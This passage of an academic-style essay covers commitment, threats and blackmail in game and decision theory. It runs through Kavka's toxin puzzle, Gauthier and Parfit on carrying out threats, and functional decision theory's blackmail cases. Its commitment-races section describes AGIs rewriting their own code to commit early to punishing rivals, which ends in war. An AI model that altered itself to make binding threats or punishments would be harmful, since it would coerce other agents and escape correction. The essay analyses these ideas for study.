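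The countess moves second in this model because her program takes the baron's rule as given. Which program was written first doesn't matter. If her program always refused, whatever his rule, and his program took that as given, he would move second even if he were a much better predictor than she was.

The commenters disagreed about whether it makes sense to speak of committing first. One argued that an agent's code already determines what it will do in every situation, so a "commitment" only reveals to the other side what was true all along. (Functional decision theory, covered in a later section, also treats a choice as the output of a procedure that others can model.) Another replied that the order still matters in practice, because if the countess learns of the baron's commitment before she has settled her own policy, paying just this once will look sensible.

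### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought properly. In his account, each agent learns about the others at its own pace while it makes its choices, and it adapts each choice to the commitments it has learned about so far, so "first" and "later" do not refer to clock time. An agent that doesn't want to adapt to the others should therefore commit before it learns about them, and the others have the same reason to hurry.

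Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation at stake. If others can observe an agent's thoughts, bluffing is impossible, so only a real commitment gives an advantage. All the agents would benefit if everyone took longer to think, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

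Kokotajlo's main example has two artificial general intelligences that each think a little about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, they end up at war.

Two standard definitions of a fair bargain are the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose that two agents have 10 units to divide, and that the second has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The first could gain at most 10 and the second at most 5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 6.7 and the second about 3.3. If each agent has adopted the standard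 that favours it, they demand a total of about 11.7 units. They disagree over less than 2 units, but each sees the other's demand as bullying, which it has committed to fight.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, and Kokotajlo considers whether this undermines the argument. He replies that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its code. Reputation might also restrain AI systems less than it restrains people, partly because the systems could make more devastating threats. He said he held his claims weakly and was not certain that the problem is big, although he added in 2020 that he thought it was among the most important things to think about. The argument shows that agents have a reason to commit early, but it includes no estimate of how often they would do so or how often their commitments would clash.

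### Replies to the problem

One reply is that a sensible agent can make other agents' commitments worthless. Suppose Ann and Bob must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing. Ann thinks $5 each is fair, and Bob has committed to demanding $6. If she accepts with probability slightly below 5/6, he averages slightly less than $5, so the commitment gains him nothing. She doesn't have to commit before he does, and she has no wish to punish him beyond removing his gain.

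The same method works in the running example. If the target pays with a probability slightly below one third, a committed threatener gains slightly less than 0 on average. But a target that faces such a threatener loses about 30 on average, compared with 10 if it paid. The policy is worthwhile only if it deters enough threats, which requires threateners who foresee it and care about what they will gain.

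The policy also requires some idea of what is fair. Bob could reverse the reasoning and punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from his, hoping that Ann will adopt his. Critics of the reply see no reason to expect all intelligent agents to settle on the same standard. Still, the policy makes disagreements less damaging. In the 10-unit example, if the first agent demands 6.7 and the second thinks 5 is fair, the second would accept about three times in four instead of always fighting. Kokotajlo would answer that an agent under pressure to commit early may do so before it is wise enough to think of such a policy.

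A player can also respond by refusing to look at the other's commitment. A driver in a blindfold can't see that the other has thrown away the steering wheel, so throwing it away achieves nothing. The blindfolded driver could still avoid some crashes by carrying a scanner that beeps only if the other car swerves. This strategy assumes that a player can choose what to learn, and that the other player knows about the blindfold. The other driver can still see the person wearing it, so putting it on is itself a commitment to act on one's existing beliefs. If both drivers wear blindfolds, they may crash.

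*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed a similar idea, that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) could resist influence by not simulating each other until they had committed. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, narrower claim is that if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposed solution might stop the overlap from turning into a disaster.

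Agents could also make conditional commitments, such as "I will refuse all threats unless I meet an agent of a certain kind". This lets them commit early and still take account of what they learn. But thinking of the right exceptions takes time. Meanwhile, an agent may discover that someone will threaten it whatever it does, and effectively give in by adding an exception for that threatener.

Another proposal is a compulsory waiting period, during which agents announce commitments that don't yet bind them. At the end, each can confirm or withdraw its commitment in light of what the others have decided. This could prevent two agents from accidentally committing to a fight, but only if both have adopted the procedure before they start racing to commit.

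### Players whose predictions would be right whatever they chose

All of these replies assume that one agent can settle its plan before it knows the other's. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, the computer scientist Ghislain Fourny (2017) removes this order. His players predict each other correctly, and would have done so whatever either of them had chosen. They are also rational in every possible case, including those that don't happen.

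The equilibria described so far are Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing their choice while the others keep theirs. Like Halpern and Pass, Fourny drops the assumption that the others would keep theirs. In his model, the other players would always have predicted the change and might have chosen differently too. He calls his alternative the perfectly transparent equilibrium and works it out for the following game, in which the row player's payoff comes first.

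| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 7, 0 | 5, 6 | 8, 5 |
| Middle | 6, 8 | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 7 |

The procedure starts with the payoff each player can guarantee. The row player gets at least 5 by choosing Top, and the column player gets at least 3 by choosing Centre. A rational player who foresaw getting less than their guarantee would have chosen something else, so the procedure eliminates every outcome that gives either player less. That leaves (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6).

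Both players know which outcomes are left, so they can recalculate their guarantees. If the row player chooses Middle, the only possible outcome is now (6, 8), which raises that player's guarantee to 6. If the column player chooses Left, the only possible outcome is also (6, 8), which raises that player's guarantee to 8. Each of the other two outcomes gives at least one player less than their guarantee, so (6, 8) is the equilibrium.

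The Nash equilibrium is (5, 6), which is worse for both players than (6, 8). The row player does better with Top whatever the column player does, and the column player's best reply to Top is Centre. Switching from (6, 8) to Top would give the row player 7 only if the column player still chose Left. Under Fourny's assumptions, the column player would have foreseen Top and avoided Left, which would have given the column player 0.

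Fourny proved that a game without tied payoffs has at most one perfectly transparent equilibrium, and that no other outcome is better for every player. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate in this equilibrium. He tested about 205 million random games with three options for each player, and about two thirds had such an equilibrium.

The assumptions are very strong, although Fourny notes that the players only need to believe them. Someone who reasons as in a Nash equilibrium, and can hide this, has a reason to exploit a player who believes in perfect transparency. Fourny therefore suggests reasoning on the assumption of perfect transparency only with players who use the same procedure.

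Chicken has no perfectly transparent equilibrium. Each driver can guarantee a payoff of 2 by swerving, and this guarantee rules out the crash. Once the crash is impossible, driving on seems to guarantee 4, but no outcome gives both drivers 4.

The same thing happens in the running example if the threatener chooses between planning to punish a refusal and planning to accept it. (The table has ties, but breaking them with tiny changes to the payoffs doesn't affect the result.) The target can guarantee −10 by paying, and the threatener can guarantee 0 by planning to accept a refusal, so the procedure eliminates refusal followed by punishment. The target then expects 0 from refusing, and the threatener expects 10 from planning to punish. No outcome gives them both what they expect, so perfect prediction on both sides doesn't determine whether the target pays.

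## Can a rational agent sincerely intend a costly punishment?

In the models discussed so far, when the target can read the threatener's intentions, a threat works only if the threatener is sincere. That sincerity mostly comes from a forfeit, a vengeful temperament or a program that runs as written. A threatener with none of these has only its own decision to punish. Can an agent decide in advance to punish, knowing that when the time comes the punishment will hurt it too and achieve nothing?

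### Kavka's deterrence paradoxes

Philosophers came to this question through nuclear weapons. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't safely bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or espionage. Yet it knows that after an attack it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people.

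Kavka called this a special deterrent situation and gave it four conditions. First, the threatener probably has to intend the punishment in order to prevent the offence. Second, the intention would very likely prevent it. Third, the threatened harm is smaller than the harm prevented, or about equal to it. Fourth, if the offence happened anyway, the threatener would have conclusive moral reasons not to punish it. Kavka thought such situations were rare because bluffing is usually worth trying. Bluffing fails when the threatener is a poor liar or a group that has to decide collectively, or when the other side is shrewd and knows the threatener well. It always fails against a target who can read intentions, so the first condition is no longer rare.

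From this, Kavka drew three conclusions he considered paradoxical. One is that it can be right to form an intention to do something wrong. People normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, since most intentions have few other effects. But a deterrent intention also changes what the other side does, and if it succeeds, the intended act never happens.

Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention to retaliate. An agent who does not treat conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive is not good, and one who does, but is still disposed to retaliate, is not rational. The nation's leader could pledge to retaliate, but in Kavka's view she would only be trying to form the intention.

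A good person in this position should therefore try to become a worse one. She might put herself through a re-education programme in the hope of becoming vengeful. Strategists had already discussed handing the decision to vengeful people or automatic machines, and Kavka pointed out that a threatener's own future self could serve the same purpose. He considered the objection that bluffing would be easier than self-corruption, and replied that she could bluff while she tried to change and keep bluffing if she failed. If the other side sees every bluff, however, she can only try to change. It would also be wrong for someone who is already vengeful to reform.

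### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's nuclear example mixes morality with rationality, and the retaliation depends on an attack that may never come. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) removes both complications. An eccentric billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner that you trust completely will check your intention at midnight. If you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you may then change your mind about drinking the toxin.

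The money is harder to get than it looks, because the scanner checks what you intend at midnight. If you plan to take the money and leave the vial alone, you do not intend to drink it, and the scanner will show this. Deciding to intend to drink it now and change your mind tomorrow is the same plan. The contract also forbids outside help, such as hiring a hypnotist or agreeing to forfeit your assets if you don't drink.

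Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, lays out the argument in steps, which can be shortened to these:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, whatever you do then, so you will have no good reason to drink.
2. The pain will give you a substantial reason not to drink.
3. You know both of these things tonight.
4. You cannot intend to do what you believe you will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
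5. So you cannot form the intention, and you cannot win the money.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth step, which Kavka defended by arguing that intentions are dispositions based on reasons for the act itself. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. He compared this to belief, which people also cannot adopt for a reward, because it depends on evidence.

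In the running example, a mind-reading target takes the billionaire's place and will pay if it sees a real intention to punish a refusal, although punishing would gain the threatener nothing. Unlike the toxin drinker, the threatener never has to act if the target pays. But Kavka's argument does not depend on how likely the act is. The threatener must still decide to punish a refusal, and it can already see that it would have no reason to do so once the target refused. A threatener who thinks ahead therefore cannot form the intention, even temporarily.

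This argument does not apply to threateners who do not think ahead, because they can sincerely intend to punish and still back down later. Nobody can deliberately fail to think ahead in order to form the intention, and Kavka's contract rules out forgetting the relevant facts on purpose. The puzzle therefore protects targets only from threateners who foresee that they would back down.

### Gauthier's first answer

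The philosopher David Gauthier thought that Kavka had the wrong idea of rational action. In a 1984 article on deterrence, he argued that carrying out a failed threat is rational if making it was. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. A sincere threat can offer a better expected result than a bluff or no threat.
2. When it does, forming the intention to punish is rational.
3. A rational agent cannot form an intention that it believes it would be irrational to carry out.
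4. So punishing a refusal must also be rational, as long as the agent still thinks that the threat was a good bet when it was made.

Philosophers had usually judged the act first, and then the intention by the act. Gauthier reversed the order. In the running example, a sincere threatener who expects nine targets in ten to pay gains 8.5 on average. On Gauthier's view, it is therefore rational to make the threat and to carry it out against the tenth target, at a loss of 5.

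In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, David Lewis (1984) rejected Gauthier's claim that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it calls for. Lewis argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right while the other is wrong. He also thought that the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised. Levy describes a similar objection for the toxin puzzle, that the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin but not a reason to drink it.

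Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, found another argument in Gauthier's article, based on the unity of a person over time. It seems odd that someone could form an intention rationally and then, without having changed, become irrational by carrying it out. Kroon answered that the same concern counts against forming the intention, since a person who otherwise refuses to do pointless harm is hardly being true to herself when she resolves to do it in this case.

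### The harvest and the lane

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew the defence of threats he had made ten years earlier. He still believed that a rational person could bind herself to a costly act, but he now set a stricter test for when she could.

He began with an example of two farmers. One has crops that will be ready next week, and her neighbour's will be ready a week after that. Both would do better by harvesting together. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so she has no reputation to protect. Once the neighbour has helped her, helping him will take work and bring her nothing. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if she really intends to return the favour. If she judges each act by its future consequences, she cannot sincerely intend to help him, so they both harvest alone.

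Gauthier proposed comparing keeping a commitment with never having made it. If keeping it leaves an agent better off than making no commitment would have, then keeping it is rational, even though breaking it would be better still. The farmer passes this test because being helped and helping in return beats harvesting alone. The toxin drinker passes too, because $1 million and a day's illness is better than neither. Gauthier noted that you would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch with a timed tube of toxin in your mouth if that convinced the billionaire. Deciding to drink is a less unpleasant way to get the same million. He answered the complaint that drinking would be mad by saying that it is mad not to be the sort of person who would drink.

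He then applied the test to a threat. In this story, two farmers share a lane to the public road and have maintained it together. The neighbour, who lives farther along, announces that he will stop helping because he knows that the other farmer needs the lane and will maintain it alone if she has to. She threatens to let it go to ruin, though both would lose more from a ruined lane than they would save on upkeep.

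The table compares the two commitments. The harvest figures come from one of Gauthier's examples. The lane figures are illustrative, because he only ranks the outcomes in that case. The last row is the running example.

| Commitment | Payoff if she never makes it | Payoff if she has to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| To return the neighbour's help | 5 (harvests alone) | 8 (both help) |
| To stop maintaining the lane | 5 (maintains it alone) | 0 (nobody maintains it) |
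| To punish a refusal | 0 | −5 |

The farmer has to keep her assurance only after it has worked, but she has to carry out her threat only after it has failed. If the neighbour stops helping anyway, letting the lane go leaves her worse off than if she had said nothing, so she has no good reason to do it. Because she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely threaten it.

This is also why Gauthier gave up his 1984 argument. Under that argument, the threatener should look back and ask whether the threat had been a good bet. When she made the threat, she believed it was her best course, but once the target refuses, she knows that it wasn't. Punishing would mean ignoring what she has just learned. A farmer whose neighbour has helped her, by contrast, has not learned that her earlier belief was wrong.

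The test also rules out some assurances. Suppose there is an 80% chance that mutual help will leave the farmer with 8 and a 20% chance that it will leave her with 0. Her average is 6.4, which beats the 5 she gets alone. But in the case where she ends up with 0, keeping her word leaves her worse off than never giving it, so under the test she need not keep it. The most she can sincerely offer is to return the help if things turn out well. The neighbour gets 10 if she returns it and 0 if she doesn't, so this offer is worth 8 to him on average, less than the 9 he gets by not helping. He turns it down, and she gets 5 instead of an average of 6.4 because she could not sincerely make an unconditional promise.

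### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Gauthier did not want to rule out all sincere threats, so he allowed some by changing what the agent compares. A firm might have a general policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices. Retaliating in one market may cost the firm more than it gains there, but the firm can ask whether it is better off than if it had never had the policy.

Suppose the threatener in the running example has a policy of threatening everyone it meets and punishing every refusal. Nine targets pay and the tenth refuses. Punishing the tenth costs 5, but the policy has brought in 90, so the threatener is still 85 better off than it would have been without the policy. Under this policy, punishing the tenth target passes the test. Gauthier also counted benefits the agent can still expect, so the threatener could punish even its first target for refusing.

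The repair does not extend to what Gauthier called apocalyptic threats, where the agent would lose more by carrying out the threat than the whole policy could ever bring in. An agent cannot sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely it is to have to carry it out. Suppose a policy is worth 500 units in total, and the agent considers adding a threat that would gain 10 units if it worked and lose 10,000 if it had to be carried out, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. The expected loss is 1 unit, so the threat would be rational under the 1984 argument. But carrying it out would leave the agent 9,500 units worse off than if it had never threatened anyone. Under the 1994 test, the agent would therefore not carry it out, so it cannot sincerely make the threat. National suicide in answer to a nuclear attack, the kind of threat that started the debate, is an obvious candidate.

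If Gauthier is right, a target should examine the policy behind a demand, including how much the threatener gains from the policy and loses by carrying out one punishment. It gains little from examining the threatener's attitude to that one demand. A threatener who has only one target and expects no others has no such policy, so the target can refuse.

Gauthier added that threats might always be irrational among fully rational persons, because the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resisting threats. If every target resisted, a policy of threatening would gain nothing and lose 5 each time, so nobody could sincerely adopt it. He offered this as a possibility and did not work it out.

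A policy of resistance also has to pass Gauthier's test, and it may not. In the running example, a target who is punished once for resisting loses 30 more than it would have by paying, so the policy leaves it better off only if resistance saves it from more than three other threats. Suppose a threatener meets many targets, each of whom will face only one threat in their life. The threatener's policy passes the test but the targets' policy fails, so the targets cannot sincerely intend to resist, and they pay. Threats could therefore survive among people who are all rational by Gauthier's standard, if threateners take part in more of these encounters than their targets do.

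### Parfit's island and the robber

All of Gauthier's theories allow a rational agent to do something that will make the rest of its life go worse, because being disposed to do it brought benefits. Parfit attacked this idea in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. He finished the essay in 1994 in reply to other writings by Gauthier, so it does not discuss the lane.

Two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One has become a threat-fulfiller, who carries out threats whatever the consequences, and tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The other sensibly becomes a threat-ignorer, since that is the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both up. Would it be rational for the threat-ignorer to refuse?

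Parfit considered three versions of Gauthier's view.

| Version | It is rational to act on a disposition if | What the threat-ignorer should do |
|---|---|---|
| A | you acquired it because you reasonably believed that it would make your life go better | Refuse, and die |
| B | you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better | Hand over the coconut, unless the disposition has done more good than it will now do harm |
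| C | you have reason to believe that having it is making your life go better now | Hand over the coconut |

Gauthier began with version A and accepted that the threat-ignorer should refuse. He later moved to version B, which was meant to avoid this result. Parfit then changed the story. In his new case, ignoring an earlier threat saved the threat-ignorer's life, and a rescue party has just landed, so the threat-ignorer would soon be free after handing over the coconut. Because acquiring the disposition to ignore threats did make the threat-ignorer's life go better, version B again recommends dying rather than handing over the coconut.

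Parfit thought that Gauthier would have to fall back on version C. That version deals with the island case, but it defeats the argument for keeping promises that Gauthier most wanted to make. Being trustworthy helps you while you are negotiating an agreement, but not when you could break it quickly and in secret.

Gauthier's policies of threatening face the same difficulty, because they too justify a present loss by past gains. Suppose the threatener who is 85 units ahead will never meet another target after the tenth. Punishing that target would lose it 5 units and bring no future gain. Parfit asked of a similar case why the threatener should "remain faithful now", and the only reason available under Gauthier's test is that the policy was worth having. If more targets are coming and will hear about the punishment, the threatener has an ordinary reason to punish, which is to protect its reputation,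 and does not need Gauthier's theory.

Parfit adapts his other case from Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Opening it is dangerous too, since the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can see that threats will no longer work and that the man is in no state to call the police, so the robber will soon leave. Until then, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

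Taking the drug was rational. Gauthier maintained that the crazy acts were rational too, because they convinced the robber. Parfit therefore supposed that the robber had watched the man take the drug and knew what it did. In this version the acts do nothing but harm, yet on Gauthier's view they are still rational, because they come from a state that was useful to be in. Parfit found this very hard to believe. He concluded that it can be rational to give yourself a disposition and irrational to act on it.

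Gauthier could reply that people do better if they believe that carrying out a costly punishment is rational. Parfit answered that the benefits of a belief are no evidence that it is true. A demon might reward people for believing that only someone called Bertie who is wearing a pink bow tie can act rationally.

I find it hard to think of a good reply to the revised robber case, but Parfit's conclusion is little comfort to anyone facing a threat.

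### Changing what the agent wants

Duncan MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argued that the agent cannot make a sincere threat under either of Gauthier's theories. Suppose the threatener adopts a disposition to punish because it is useful. Once the target has seen the disposition and responded to it, a different disposition becomes the most useful. The threatener's desires have not changed, and they now favour leaving the refusal unpunished. It will therefore revert to its old way of choosing, and the target can foresee this.

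MacIntosh also found the 1994 theory incoherent because it seems to both recommend and forbid the same step. It forbids sincere threats that would leave the agent worse off if they failed. But it also recommends taking useful steps, and one of these might be arranging to be brainwashed into being able to make such a threat.

His solution is for the agent to first change what it wants. A leader who wants to minimise all harm would come to want to minimise all harm except the harm of carrying out a threat she had to make. She would not have to become cruel in general. MacIntosh had already argued for changes of this kind in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991).

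In the running example, suppose the threatener acquires a desire to punish refusals that is worth 6 units to it. Punishing then yields 6 − 5 = 1, and letting a refusal go yields 0. The threatener now has a reason to punish, so it can intend to do so even on Kavka's account of intention. Its old desires gave it a reason to acquire the new one, because having the new one gets targets to pay. Once it has changed, it prefers both to punish refusals and to keep its new desire, so it does not revert. When it then tells the target that it will punish a refusal, it is really giving a warning.

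This is close to Kavka's self-corruption, except that MacIntosh thinks rationality requires it. He claims that a fully rational agent would need no drug or hypnotist, because its desires would change by themselves when a change would serve them, much as beliefs change in response to evidence. The comparison is doubtful, because a reward for wanting something seems more like a reward for believing something than like evidence. Evidence changes a belief by bearing on whether it is true, and Kavka's point was that a reward for believing something has no such effect.

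Lewis had considered a similar idea in a footnote. To implant an intention in yourself, you would have to implant a desire that would move you to act on it, and acting on it would then seem to be rational. He replied that it would be rational only in a minimal sense. The act would satisfy the new desire but would not serve your desires taken as a whole. MacIntosh's leader has a better answer to this than someone who has merely added a thirst for revenge, since she has adjusted her old desire to make room for the new one. Whether anyone can do this by reasoning alone is a question about psychology, which neither argument settles. (Anger that others can see may do something similar for people without any reasoning at all.)

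MacIntosh's agent acquires a desire to punish people who refuse, but only those whom the threat had some chance of influencing. If it discovers that a target would have refused whatever the agent did, it has no reason to punish that target. So a target who is visibly beyond influence would be safe even from a threatener who had changed its desires in this way, though not from one with a cruder desire for revenge.

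### What a target can conclude

Much of this dispute is about which acts should be called rational. A target can leave that question open, because it only needs to know whether the threatener would punish. Kavka's corrupted leader, MacIntosh's altered leader and Parfit's threat-fulfiller would all punish, and a target who saw this should put p close to 1 in each case.

The arguments make a strong case that a threatener is harmless to a mind reader if it judges each act by its future consequences, knows that it will go on doing so, and cannot change itself or commit itself in advance. The target can see when it is bluffing, and the threatener cannot sincerely intend to carry out its threats. Kroon disputes even this, arguing that a fully rational agent can form and keep a deterrent intention while knowing that it would be irrational to act on it.

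A rational agent can still threaten a mind reader if it has the means to turn itself into an agent that would punish. Kavka, Parfit and MacIntosh all accept that it can have good reason to do this. Its rationality would then lead it to make the change, and agents in a commitment race would hurry to do so. A target who knows only that its opponent was rational in the past should check whether the opponent has changed itself since.

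The puzzle also depends on how accurately the target can read the threatener's intentions. Wapner (2024) reworks the toxin case with a fallible lie detector, and reports estimates that current methods are right 70–80% of the time, for both truthful statements and lies. At that accuracy, someone who falsely claims that they will drink the toxin still wins the million 20–30% of the time without getting ill, while someone who makes the claim sincerely wins it 70–80% of the time.

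Suppose the target of a threat pays 10 units when it reads "sincere" and refuses when it reads "bluff", and that either reading is right with probability q. Carrying out the punishment loses the threatener 5 units. A bluffer averages 10 × (1 − q). A sincere threatener averages 10 × q − 5 × (1 − q), because it has to punish whenever the target mistakes it for a bluffer. The two are equal when q is 0.6, and bluffing is better below that. At 75% accuracy a bluffer averages 2.5 units and a sincere threatener 6.25, so a bluffer would give up to 3.75 units per encounter to become sincere, for example through a drug or a device.

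## Should a target pay a blackmailer who can predict it?

When a blackmailer can predict how each target will respond, a target benefits from being someone who would refuse to pay. But if the blackmailer threatens such a target anyway, refusing may harm it far more than paying would. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, disagree about whether the target should then pay.

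### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted your choice, and she put the million in the closed box only if she expected you to take that box alone.

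An agent that follows causal decision theory compares what its possible acts would cause and treats everything they cannot affect as fixed. The predictor has already left, so the agent's choice cannot change whether she filled the closed box. Since taking both boxes brings $1,000 more either way, the agent takes both. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the closed box empty, in which case the agent gets only $1,000.

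An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about how well off it will be, and picks the option with the best expected outcome given that evidence. People who take only the closed box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000, so the agent takes only the closed box. If that box were also transparent and the agent saw the million inside, its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents, and it would take both.

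*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third theory, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defended it in a philosophy journal. Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function that turns beliefs and observations into an act. The agent asks which output would have the best results, counting every place where someone computes the same function. If two working calculators add 6,288 and 1,048, it makes no sense to imagine one showing a different sum while the other stays the same. A predictor who has modelled the agent accurately is like the second calculator. When the agent imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines that the predictor foresaw this and left the closed box empty. It therefore takes only the closed box, without believing that its act changes the past.

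Yudkowsky and Soares named their example agents Carl (causal), Eve (evidential) and Fiona (functional). Carl and Eve use what they see to rule out possibilities. Fiona uses it only to identify which situation her decision procedure is responding to, and she still weighs what would happen in other situations. So she leaves the $1,000 behind even when both boxes are transparent and she can see the million. The predictor filled the box because it foresaw that Fiona would leave the $1,000 on seeing it full.

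### Mechanical Blackmail

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein devised a blackmail problem in which Fiona acts differently from both of the others. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares call Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the target, and she has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1 million, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts perfectly what the target would do on receiving her letter, and she starts the program only if she expects to be paid. The question is whether a target who receives the letter should pay.

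The program removes the difficulty that Kavka and Gauthier studied. The blackmailer doesn't need to intend a pointless punishment, because she will have no further decision to make. The target knows that the threat is sincere.

Carl pays because the program is already running, and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. Eve pays too, because once she has the letter, "I paid" is much better news than "I refused". The blackmailer can foresee this reasoning, so she sends the letter to both.

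Fiona refuses to pay. The blackmailer decides whether to write by predicting how her decision procedure would respond to a letter. If it would pay, the blackmailer sends the letter and she loses $1,000. If it would refuse, the blackmailer sends nothing and she loses nothing. She prefers to lose nothing, so her procedure refuses, and a perfect predictor never writes to her.

A predictor who sometimes makes mistakes is a better test, since Fiona might then really be holding the letter. Suppose the blackmailer always recognises a target who would pay, but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e. A policy of paying loses $1,000 every time, while a policy of refusing loses an average of $1,000,000 × e. These losses are equal when e = 0.1%.

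Yudkowsky and Soares give an example on each side of this threshold. If e is 0.09%, refusing loses $900 on average, so Fiona refuses, even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1 million. In their other example she pays. They print the error rate as 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would lose only $110 on average, and she should refuse. They apparently meant 0.11%, which gives an average loss of $1,100.

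The break-even error rate is the demand divided by the harm, which is also Ellsberg's formula for the critical risk. Ellsberg's target compares this ratio with the chance of punishment if it refuses now. In Mechanical Blackmail that chance is 1, so the target pays. Fiona instead compares the ratio with the chance that a refuser would be threatened. In the running example, she refuses if the threatener mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in four.

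So Fiona does not refuse every threat. If the blackmailer were only as accurate as Newcomb's predictor and mistook 1% of refusers for payers, refusing would lose her $10,000 on average, and she would pay. She refuses only if the blackmailer makes this mistake rarely enough. If the blackmailer also missed half of the people who would pay, a policy of paying would cost her just $500 on average, so she would refuse only if the blackmailer mistook fewer than 0.05% of refusers for payers.

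Refusers can also protect other people. Each letter sent to a refuser by mistake costs the blackmailer as much as 1,000 payments bring in. If her predictions are wrong 0.09% of the time and more than about 53% of targets would refuse, she would lose money on average by writing to everyone she expected to pay.

Carl and Eve would both pay for a way to bind themselves to refuse, but Carl would have to do it early. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent that follows causal decision theory should pay to commit itself to refusing blackmail if it learns that someone is about to steal its source code. Once the thief has a copy, the agent can no longer affect the thief's prediction by changing itself, so it no longer has that reason to pay.

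Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if binding yourself to refuse is rational, then so is predictably acting as if you had. Parfit denied this inference, concluding that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. Fiona's reasoning resembles Gauthier's 1984 defence of carrying out failed threats, though she is the target rather than the threatener. She judges her refusal by how good a bet the policy was before the letter came. Under Gauthier's stricter 1994 test she would have to pay, because a refuser who receives the letter loses $1 million and would have lost only $1,000 without the policy.

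### XOR Blackmail

A second problem from Soares and Fallenstein, XOR blackmail, contains no threat despite its name. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a letter. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. (XOR means "exactly one of the two".) The letter explains all this.

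Eve pays because, once she has the letter, paying would mean she has no termites. Carl and Fiona refuse because paying has no effect on the termites. It affects only whether the letter comes to people with termites or to people without them. The predictor doesn't harm anyone who refuses, and he makes money only from people who choose the act that would be the best news. Carl is immune to this trick, but he still pays in Mechanical Blackmail.

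### When the letter has already arrived

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published the objections he had made as a journal referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In one example, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you, and a blackmailer will keep quiet about it for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing sends no useful signal. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He grants that you might well have avoided the blackmail if you had been a different kind of person, but says that this "isn't on the table" now.

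Yudkowsky and Soares defend Fiona by arguing that Mechanical Blackmail is a fair problem, meaning that the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, including how it would behave in situations that never arise. The blackmailer considers only whether the target would pay, not how it reasons, and any target can avoid most of her letters by being disposed to refuse. This explains why refusers do well as a group, but it doesn't give a refuser who has received a letter a reason that Schwarz would accept, because he thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it. He admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

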